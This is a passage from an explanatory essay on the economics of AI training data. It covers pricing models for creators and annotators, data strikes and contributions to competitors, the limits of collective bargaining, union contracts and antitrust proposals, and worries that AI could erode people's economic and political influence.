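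Dai and colleagues accept that a developer could keep its original writers if it could set separate prices for the two kinds of work. Buyers of expert data already do this to some extent. They accept only tasks on which the current model fails, and they pay specialists several times what they pay people to tag videos. The curse better fits bulk licences such as Google's, which covers all of Reddit's posts for a single annual fee. Their economic model also assumes that a developer considers only its immediate profit and that accuracy comes only from human work. The ceiling on accuracy doesn't apply in mathematics, where AI models can practise against a proof checker.

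### A price per unit and a fixed sum

Dai and colleagues propose a data intermediary that sells all the creators' work together. It can't charge only the efficient price of 1 per unit, because the developer would then pay exactly what the translator's work was worth to it and have no reason to buy. The intermediary therefore uses a two-part tariff, in which a price per unit gets creators to put in the right amount of effort and a fixed sum divides the gain.

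The following comparison of the translator's work assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining strength, neither has another offer, and the intermediary costs nothing to run.

| Arrangement | Units supplied | Price per unit | Fixed sum | Developer's gain | Translator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single buyer sets a price | 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Efficient price alone | 1 | 1 | None | 0 | 0.5 |
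| Two-part tariff | 1 | 1 | 0.25 back to the developer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The deduction of 0.25 doesn't weaken the translator's incentive, because it stays the same however much work the translator does. If the developer offered this contract itself, it could raise the deduction to 0.5 and keep the whole gain, so creators need somebody to bargain for them. With many creators, the intermediary divides their part of the gain using weights related to the Shapley value, which give the most original creators the largest shares.

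To set these amounts, the intermediary has to know how original each creator is, how much effort they made, what it cost them and what everyone could earn elsewhere. Dai and colleagues assume it knows all this and present the plan as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. In practice, the intermediary could use test results and rubric scores as signs of effort, but originality is harder to judge, and creators have a reason to exaggerate theirs. The intermediary might also put its own interests ahead of its members'.

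New work is also hard to price. A novel from 2010 has a sales history that shows what readers thought it was worth. If people start writing mainly for AI training, no other market will indicate what their work is worth, and methods for measuring each person's contribution are still too unreliable to set prices instead.

Research on competing sellers also favours flexible prices. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *When data doesn’t play by the rules* (2026) models several firms competing to sell nonrival datasets. If every firm charges a flat price per unit, prices may never settle, because some firm can always earn more by changing its own. If the price per unit can vary with the quantity, a stable set of prices always exists. A two-part tariff is one way to make the average price vary with quantity, but the result doesn't show that anyone would produce more data.

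### Creators who get paid but lose their customers

A platform can also pay creators directly. Luo and colleagues found that this can push creators' own work off the market, and they give formulas for how large the effect can be.

Customers of a picture site differ in taste, which the model represents as a position *x* between 0 and 1. The weaker creator, L, has a style at 0, and the stronger one, H, has a style at 1. A picture is worth less to customers whose taste is further from its style, whereas an AI generator trained on both creators can match any taste exactly. If *q* is quality and *P* is price, a customer's options are worth

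*U*(L) = *q*(L) − *P* − *x*

*U*(H) = *q*(H) − *P* − (1 − *x*)

*U*(AI) = *q*(AI) − *P*(AI).

The platform charges one price for both creators' pictures and another for generated ones. Each creator receives a share *α* of the sales of their own pictures. If the platform also pays for training data, the two creators split the same share of the generator's revenue. With *D* for the number of customers, creator *j* receives

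without payment for data: *α* × *D*(*j*) × *P*

with payment for data: *α* × [*D*(*j*) × *P* + ½ × *D*(AI) × *P*(AI)].

Creators leave, and take their data with them, if they earn less than it costs to keep their work on the site. The table applies the formulas to Luo and colleagues' illustrative values, assuming there are 1,000 customers and the largest possible mismatch in taste lowers what pictures are worth to a customer by $100. The stronger creator's pictures are worth $70, and the weaker creator's $40, to a customer whose taste matches exactly. Creators get 30% of revenue.

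| | Data unpaid | Data paid |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of a generated picture | $55 | $55 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the generator | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's gain after costs | $0 | $7,100 |
| Stronger creator's gain after costs | $2,800 | $8,100 |
| Customers' gain | $6,200 | $300 |
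| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
| Total gain | $51,900 | $54,400 |

Without payment for data, the platform has to let the weaker creator make 49 sales to keep her, because her 30% share of the revenue from those sales just covers her costs of about $516. With payment, she gets about $7,600 from the generator's revenue and stays without selling any pictures, so the platform can raise the price of human-made pictures.

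The total gain rises because more people get a picture that suits their taste. Customers lose nearly all their gain, because the platform charges them the full value of a generated picture. In this example the platform earns less when it pays for data, so it would pay only if the law required it. If creators' costs were close to the highest level the model allows, the platform would choose to pay, because keeping the weaker creator through sales of cheap pictures would cost it more.

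Quality-weighted pay gives each creator a share based on how much their work improves the generator. It leaves every price and sale in the table unchanged but moves about $2,100 from the weaker creator to the stronger one. The weaker creator still gains about $5,000. In this example, she would leave only if her pictures were about a tenth as useful for training as assumed in the model.

The result depends on how easily customers can get what they want from the generator. If writing a good prompt took each customer effort worth more than about $36, the weaker creator would win back some sales. The result also depends on her ability to withdraw her data. A platform with permanent rights to her old pictures would have less reason to protect her sales, even if it paid nothing for training.

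The model holds each creator's quality fixed, so it can't show whether a share of AI revenue would lead to new pictures. Luo and colleagues leave that question open.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) is more hopeful about payments by a platform. In its model, creators can make something by hand at a cost, generate something with AI for free or do nothing. AI produces too much work on popular subjects and too little for niche audiences. Suppose 10% of the audience wants nature documentaries but only 2.5% of new videos are about nature. In one version of the model, a nature video then earns twice as much as a video on a subject where supply matches demand. A platform can attract more human work by paying a further bonus for such videos, without detecting which videos AI made.

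On Chaimanowong's platform, a bonus for scarce subjects brings in human-made videos because people who use the generator get a random video, which is rarely a nature documentary, while someone who films by hand can make one every time. Luo and colleagues instead assume that a generator can match any taste exactly. Current generators are much closer to that assumption than to a random draw, so the bonus would probably bring in many generated videos too. It might still work for subjects that a generator can't portray truthfully, such as last week's flood. Chaimanowong's platform also doesn't sell a generator, so it doesn't profit when customers abandon human work.

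### When underpaid annotators leave

Developers can lose data by paying too little for it. In *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) model a developer that repeatedly buys data from the same annotators. Their fair price is the most the developer could pay, which is the smaller of its budget and the data's value to it. Annotators who get the fair price come back, but those who get less may not. In the simulation, an annotator who gets half the fair price comes back half the time.

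Suppose a dataset is worth 2 to the developer, whose budget is 1, and the developer values each round 95% as much as the one before. If it always pays the fair price of 1, it gains 1 each round, for a total of 20 over time. If it always pays 0.5, it gains 1.5 at first, but the annotator soon leaves and the total is only about 2.9. A developer that planned to buy once would pay as little as it could. In this example, underpaying is better only if the developer values the next round less than half as much as the current one.

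Zhang and colleagues then simulated 100 rounds with ten sellers and two developers, one with a large budget and one with a small one. They compared their fair price with three lower ones, including a flat price set at a tenth of the data's average value to imitate current practice. Under all three lower prices, sellers left and trade collapsed. The developer with the large budget gained most overall from paying the fair price. The one with the small budget did worse at first, because it couldn't afford much of the larger supply, and benefited only later.

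The simulation's results follow largely from its assumption that underpaid sellers leave and nobody replaces them. Mercor can usually replace a discouraged copywriter from its huge pool of experts, but replacing one of the few people who understand a rare disease would be much harder. Low pay is therefore most likely to hurt developers in the fields where frontier data is scarcest, and they may not notice until those experts have gone. The simulation also assumes that developers and annotators have the same information about what each dataset is worth, which is seldom true.

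### Buyers who inspect the data

Developers can test data whose value sellers can only guess, and He and colleagues show how they profit from this.

Suppose that half of all datasets are worth 100 to the developer and the other half are worth 20. Each seller has a hint about which kind it holds, and the hint is right 80% of the time. The seller asks for the average value of a dataset with that hint, which is 84 if the hint is encouraging and 36 if it is discouraging. The developer inspects every dataset and buys only those worth 100. One dataset in ten is worth 100 but priced at 36, so a developer choosing among 50 sellers can expect to find five such bargains. If the hints were always right, each seller would ask for exactly what its dataset was worth, and there would be no bargains.

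A single developer facing a single seller can do even better by making one final offer that just covers the seller's cost of preparing the data, whether the data is good or poor. If the developer offered more for good data, the seller would learn that the data was good.

The example with many sellers assumes they are rather naive. A seller who understands that the developer buys only good datasets should ask for nearly 100, because the developer would refuse a poor one at 36 anyway. He and colleagues also consider sellers who reason this way. When many of them compete to supply one developer, prices fall towards the sellers' costs, and the developer still gains from knowing which dataset is best. The hospital with the most useful records may then earn little more than one with ordinary records, and so have little reason to collect better ones.

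Good data can still earn a high price if the developer wants a very capable model. In He and colleagues' model, the computing needed to build an AI that can do a share *z* of all tasks is

(1 − *z*)^(−1/*b*) − 1,

where *b* is the quality of the data. To reach 75% of tasks, a developer needs 3 units of computing with data of quality 1, but only 1 unit with data of quality 2. To reach 99%, it needs 99 units with the worse data and 9 with the better. The better data therefore saves 2 units in the first case and 90 in the second. This helps to explain why the largest developers pay so much for expert work while ordinary text earns very little, although the exact numbers depend on a simple formula.

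He and colleagues suggest that independent testers could certify data, so that sellers would know its value before they named a price. Contractors who write "stumpers" already learn a little about that value, because they see whether the current model fails at a task before they submit it. But they don't see how much the task improves the next model, which determines the task's value to the buyer.

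### How to tell which model is right

These models make opposite assumptions about whether developers can recognise good data. The curse of precision requires a developer that can't tell original work from imitations, while He and colleagues assume one that judges every dataset perfectly. Developers probably come closer to He and colleagues' assumption when they order a few thousand tasks from chemists and measure the effect, and closer to Dai and colleagues' when they license a whole website. Certification would help the chemists, whereas the website's best writers need someone to identify them.

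The models also differ in what payment can change. In Dai and colleagues' model, people choose how hard to work, and in Chaimanowong's, they choose whether to work by hand. In the other models, the quality of each person's data is fixed, and people decide only whether to stay or what to charge. Those models can explain why data leaves a market, but they can't predict whether more money would lead an engineer to spend another month investigating a fault. None of the models includes crowding out, so they describe paid experts better than volunteers.

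Vendors could test the originality penalty with their existing records. If the penalty exists, pay and output should rise when a second developer starts ordering work in a field, especially for people whose tasks resemble nobody else's. Vendors could also randomly vary pay for the same kind of task and measure what a model learns from the new submissions. If higher pay brought in mainly submissions that taught the model little new, it would mean that imitators respond to pay more strongly than experts do, as the curse of precision assumes.

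Luo and colleagues based their payment rule on Shutterstock's fund for contributors whose pictures train AI. A useful study would compare photographers who joined the fund with similar ones who opted out. It would need to track the prices and sales of their pictures as well as their new uploads, because a photographer could earn more from the fund while uploading fewer pictures each year.

Mercor could test the Fairshare model using its pay cut for people who tag videos, by comparing the earlier work of those who accepted the lower rate with that of those who refused. To test the inspection advantage, a data marketplace could give a random half of its sellers the results of a developer's tests before they set their prices. If He and colleagues are right, those sellers would ask more for their best data and the developer would find fewer bargains.

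## How much bargaining power data gives people

Contributors can get better terms than a developer first offers only if refusing would hurt the developer. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as the influence people gain over technology companies whose products depend on their data. People use this influence by making a company's technology worse or a competitor's better, or by threatening to.

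In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. People can also give their data to a competitor they prefer, which Vincent and colleagues call conscious data contribution. Some people also poison data by supplying false information. Studies suggest that corrupting 3% or less of a training set can noticeably change a model's classifications. But poisoning is deceptive and may be illegal, and a company that detects and deletes the false data loses no more than it would in a strike. Contributors can also bargain as a group by threatening to strike or move to a competitor.

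One person who refuses to share their data achieves almost nothing. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a woman who cut the largest technology companies out of her life for six weeks. She struggled with basic tasks, and the companies didn't notice.

### Simulated strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. They deleted the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system and counted how many of the films each person liked appeared among its top suggestions. Strikers could still use the system, but it ranked films for them by average rating instead of by their own taste. The researchers measured how much a strike by 30% of users reduced the benefit of personalized recommendations.

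| | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit lost across all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by people not on strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger system, the strike mostly hurt the strikers themselves, who gave up their personal recommendations. Everyone else's recommendations hardly got worse, because the remaining ratings contained much the same patterns. A strike would have needed 77% of users to hurt the others as much as a strike by 30% did in the smaller system.

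A data strike against a language model would probably be even weaker. A novelist who keeps a new book out of the training data still gets the same chatbot, which leaves only the smaller effect, the loss to everyone else. Pretraining datasets are also far larger than 20 million film ratings.

Strikes by groups with unusual tastes were more effective. When half of the women went on strike, recommendation accuracy fell about four times as much for the other women as for men. For users under 18, the ratio was nine. The overall losses were below 0.4%, but the differences suggest that a strike does the most harm where few other people supply similar data.

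Boycotts hurt the company far more than data strikes do. When 30% of users left the smaller system altogether, the share of liked films it could show fell from 77.4% to 53.9%, whereas a strike lowered it only to 76.7%. People who pay for AI products may therefore have more influence as customers than as data contributors.

A strike by 30% of users would be hard to organise. At Netflix it would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Vincent and his co-authors call 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers had at some time bought or boycotted something for political reasons. But that share includes everyone who had ever joined any such campaign, and they would not necessarily all join the same one.

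A group's bargaining power depends on how well its members coordinate as well as how many take part. Gig workers and musicians have reason to change their data together to steer a platform's model, for example to raise fares on a ride-hailing app. In the model of such campaigns in *Performative Prediction* (2023), influence grows with the share of people who take part. In experiments in *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025), participants who followed the plan imperfectly could cut a campaign's success rate from 100% to just under 60%.

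### Giving data to a competitor

In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a large company that holds everyone's data and a small competitor that starts with none. They tested two recommendation tasks and two tasks that involved classifying images or text. When 20% of users gave the competitor their data, it got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on every task. In some cases, 5% of users were enough to get it halfway.

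Data strikes are weak because a company can lose most of its data and keep most of the benefit. If 20% of the data gives a company 80% of the benefit, a strike by four fifths of users removes only a fifth of the benefit. A competitor with that 20% would perform as well as the large company does after the strike. Since data is nonrival, people can also help a competitor with their data while still using their current product.

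But better data may not make the competitor a threat if it lacks money or computing power, as Vincent and Hecht acknowledge in their co-authored framework. A new AI developer can already copy much of the public web, so contributions would help it most by supplying private material, such as the case notes of a network of clinics.

### The ceiling on what a developer will concede

However well people organise, a developer will concede no more than the smaller of two amounts, what it would lose without their data and what a substitute would cost. If the substitute is imperfect, its cost includes the value it fails to supply. The ceiling is therefore

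the smaller of *V* and *S* + (1 − *q*)*V*,

where *V* is what the data is worth to the developer, *S* is the price of the substitute, and *q* is the share of the value that the substitute supplies.

Suppose that 2,000 structural engineers hold inspection reports that would add $40 million to a developer's profit. The figures below are invented.

| Best substitute | Price | Share of value supplied | Most the developer would concede | Per engineer |
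|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $40 million | $20,000 |
| Reports by other engineers | $25 million | 100% | $25 million | $12,500 |
| Early synthetic reports | $2 million | 70% | $14 million | $7,000 |
| Better synthetic reports | $1 million | 95% | $3 million | $1,500 |

Cheaper synthetic data lowers the ceiling on what the engineers could get, but its quality matters more than its price. Even if the early synthetic reports were free, the ceiling would still be $12 million, because the developer would lack the 30% that only real inspections supply. As synthetic data improves, the engineers' bargaining power shrinks to the value of the frontier data it still can't provide. The actual price may be below the ceiling, because it depends on how long each side can wait, and the engineers probably need the money sooner.

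A single engineer has far less bargaining power because the other 1,999 sets of reports cover most of the same faults. If one engineer refused, the developer might lose only $2,000, or nothing if another engineer had inspected the same bridges. Likewise, the model was no worse when either of the two owners of near-identical medical records withdrew alone.

A large group can have the same weakness if it is incomplete. Suppose a quarter of the engineers don't join, and their reports alone give the developer 80% of the value. The other 1,500 can threaten to withhold only the remaining $8 million of value, or about $5,300 each. Meanwhile, the engineers who didn't join can sell their reports, which gives every member a reason to leave. An organiser would do better to recruit nearly everyone in a narrow specialty than a third of a whole profession.

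The law limits how much bargaining power people get from their published work. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, for example, an AI company that wants to train on a book can buy a copy from a shop instead of getting a licence.

### Data already handed over and data still to come

Developers already hold copies of most of what people have published. Someone who stops posting today can't withdraw what a model learned from last year's posts. European and Californian law lets people delete some personal data, but a company may keep the models it trained on that data, a practice that Vincent and colleagues call "data laundering". In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission went further and made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Nobody has applied that remedy to a leading language model.

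Bargaining power therefore comes mainly from the flow of new data, and how much power people have depends on how fast the old data goes out of date. If general text has a half-life of seven years, as the 2020 estimate suggests, a developer's archive would lose only about 9% of its usefulness during a year in which nobody wrote anything. Few groups could strike for that long. If news loses half its value every week, an archive of it would keep only about 6% of its value after four weeks. Reporters and people who discuss new software on forums can therefore make a much stronger threat to stop writing than historians, even if the historians' work is better.

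AI developers control part of the supply of new training data. Radsch distinguishes between the data a firm holds, its power to decide who gets access to new data, and the data its own products collect as people use them. Google has 15 platforms with more than 500 million users each. It trains on YouTube videos but has told other companies that training on them breaks YouTube's terms. A writer who blocks Google's crawler may still give it training data through searches, uploads and documents.

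Trask and Strahm's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* describes four ways developers respond when laws and owners close off data: generating synthetic data, letting models use more computing on each answer, hiring people to produce specialised data, and collecting more data from their own users. Trask and Strahm regard synthetic data as only a compressed form of the data it derives from, which is about right for new facts but not for mathematics. All four responses are substitutes in the sense of the formula above, so a long enough strike gives a developer time to lower its own ceiling.

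### What publishers and unions have won

Publishers have tried to control access to their work by blocking AI crawlers. Blocking fails if a crawler pretends to be an ordinary visitor, and Stan (2026), in *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, reports that 300 publishers lobbied Congress in September 2026 for a law against this. The law would set fines of up to $53,000 per violation for AI crawlers that hide their identity. The campaign suggests that blocking alone hasn't worked well enough. If the bill passed and regulators enforced it, 1,000 violations could cost a developer $53 million, more than many licences cost.

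Blocking has worked better for large platforms. Reddit restricted access to its posts and then sold that access, but the people who wrote the posts had no say in the sale. European users of Facebook and Instagram did win a concession themselves. Radsch notes that Meta let them opt out of AI training after a user backlash and lawsuits under European data protection law. Their legal rights probably mattered more than the threat of lost data, since users elsewhere were angry too.

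Hollywood's unions have gone furthest in putting limits on AI into contracts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) summarises what they gained in 2023 after long strikes. Studios can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require writers to use AI. Actors won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has since negotiated human oversight of AI-assisted journalism in some newsrooms.

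The 2026 contracts added less. The writers' agreement runs until May 2030, and the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026) confirms that it keeps all the 2023 protections. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found little about AI in the summary except a new obligation that makes it slightly harder for studios to license writers' work for AI training but does not let writers block it. Actors ratified a four-year contract in June, and their union's leaders say it protects them against synthetic performers. More than 90% voted in favour, but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

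The Hollywood writers' and actors' unions got their bargaining power in 2023 from withholding work rather than data, because studios needed new scripts and performances. Their contracts bind studios, not AI developers, so they can't stop a developer from training on films it obtained another way. The protection also depends on studios continuing to need writers, which is less certain for 2030 than it was for 2023.

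People who train AI for a living are more closely connected to the developers but have less bargaining power. In 2023 more than 150 content moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union. Mercor's contractors have relied on lawsuits instead. Vincent and Hecht point out that workers on online task platforms have organised successfully before. But secrecy and competition from workers abroad make it harder to bargain, and a win against a vendor may not affect the developer behind it. Workers in small specialties have the best chance, because a vendor couldn't replace a few hundred of them if they refused work as a group.

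### Permission to bargain together

American antitrust law generally forbids independent sellers to agree on a price, so freelance writers risk a lawsuit if they refuse as a group to license their work for less than a set fee. Employees who bargain through a union are exempt. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) call for a "safe harbour" rule to protect groups that bargain with AI developers. They argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero and leaves people with little reason to produce it. They think antitrust agencies could help by clarifying the existing rules, without waiting for Congress.

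RadicalxChange proposes letting qualifying groups negotiate in good faith and go to binding arbitration if talks fail. Arbitration would make a large difference, because a developer with good substitutes could otherwise walk away. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Meta walked away by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, evidently because it expected to lose less by going without news than by paying. Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year.

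The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively "without incurring antitrust liability". It adds that such a law should not address when or whether developers need a licence, and it holds that training on copyrighted material is lawful. Writers could then negotiate a price together, but a developer that could lawfully train without their permission would not need to pay it. The antitrust protection would therefore mainly help people who have something a developer can't simply copy, such as work they haven't yet written.

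Critics of joint bargaining can reasonably object that it creates a legal cartel. Startups might struggle to pay the collective fee unless it depended on revenue, as in the Indian proposal. Large publishers might also dominate the negotiations, though giving individual members a vote would reduce that problem.

Congress has moved slowly on bargaining rights. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let news publishers bargain jointly with platforms, has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee without reaching a floor vote, according to RadicalxChange. The Protect Working Musicians Act, which Representative Deborah Ross introduced in 2023 and reintroduced in 2026, would let independent musicians and labels bargain with AI developers and streaming services but wouldn't set rates (Houghton 2026, *Indie Artists May Soon Negotiate Directly with AI, Streamers*).

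Another bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work. This would also strengthen their bargaining power, since a group can hardly threaten to withdraw material if it doesn't know whether the model uses it. Members of both parties support the bill, but Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that Congress could still leave the whole subject to the courts. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

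### If nobody needs people's work or data

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry that people could lose influence as well as income. Their 2025 series of essays describes an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse. A government that relies on oil revenue doesn't need productive, taxpaying citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. They argue that governments and companies everywhere would be in a similar position if AI did most of the work. They want to spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before that happens.

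*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, soldiers, officials and artists. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose power over these institutions without anyone seizing it, and each institution could drift away from what people want. Changes in one would speed up changes in the others. For example, a company that earns more from AI could spend more on lobbying, and a state that depends on that company's taxes would have more reason to give in.

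The economic part of the argument depends on wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can do every job and puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live on at about one in three within 20 years. In Barnett's simplest model, the wage is

*a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*,

where *L* is labour, including AI workers, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* are numbers between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies labour by ten while everything else stays the same, wages fall to about 40% of their old level. Better technology and more capital would push them up again, and Barnett expects this to work for many years. In the long run, though, innovation slows and resources such as land and energy stay limited.

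Barnett says low wages need not mean low living standards, because people could live on dividends, public support or charity. This is also one of the main objections to the intelligence curse. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet governments rarely ignore them, because they vote. Norway kept the strong democratic institutions it had before it found oil. Another objection is that AI could help citizens understand policy and organise, if it reliably does what its users ask.

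The examples of pensioners and Norway are good reasons to doubt that people will inevitably lose political influence, but they are less reassuring about how long people would keep it. Pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire themselves. Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army. No country has tested whether voting rights survive when a government needs almost nobody's work, so the arguments on both sides rest on analogy.

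Data can delay people's loss of influence but probably can't prevent it, since the technology that replaces their work also produces substitutes for their data. Vincent argues that even synthetic data and reinforcement learning still rely heavily on human data, but accepts that this may eventually change. People with bargaining power now would therefore do well to trade it for things that outlast it, such as legal rights, shares or board seats, because higher fees for data such as rubrics last only as long as the orders.

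### Influence over how developers build and use AI

Vincent, Prewitt and Li want groups of data producers to bargain over what their data is used for and what developers must report, as well as money. A hospital network could license its records on condition that the developer publishes how well the model performs for each group of patients, or that it doesn't sell the model to insurers for rejecting claims. The Hollywood contracts are a precedent, since several of their AI terms limit what studios may do.

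The ceiling applies to these conditions too. In the engineers' example with early synthetic reports, the developer would concede up to $14 million in total. It might accept a reporting requirement that costs $1 million a year, but it wouldn't give up a $100 million defence contract. People can therefore use their data to win low-cost conditions, such as disclosure, credit or an outside audit. They are very unlikely to make a leading developer pause, because delay could cost it billions and a competitor bound by fewer conditions could go ahead.

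The main exception would be data that is both dangerous and hard to replace. If only a few laboratories hold detailed measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread, they could keep that knowledge out of a model for some time by refusing to share it. Such a strike would aim to withhold the data permanently, and every holder would have to take part, since one leak would be enough to make the data available for training.

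A public stake in AI companies could change how people use whatever influence they have. One worry raised at a RadicalxChange discussion was that people who receive money from owning AI companies might stop objecting to how AI is used. But RadicalxChange expects ownership to give people a reason to shape AI as well as support it. Under the Sanders plan, a safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10% would cost each American about $103 a year. Most people would probably accept that to prevent a serious harm, but an industry campaign could make the loss sound large.

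A data strike that cost AI companies $14 million would barely affect anyone's dividend from a public stake in those companies, so the stake would give people little financial reason to oppose the strike. The risk that a stake discourages people from objecting is greatest for rules that affect the whole industry. A stake that only pays people gives them something to lose by objecting and leaves decisions with the companies. Voting rights could reduce this risk. If citizens could elect the people who vote the fund's shares, they could object even if developers no longer needed their data.
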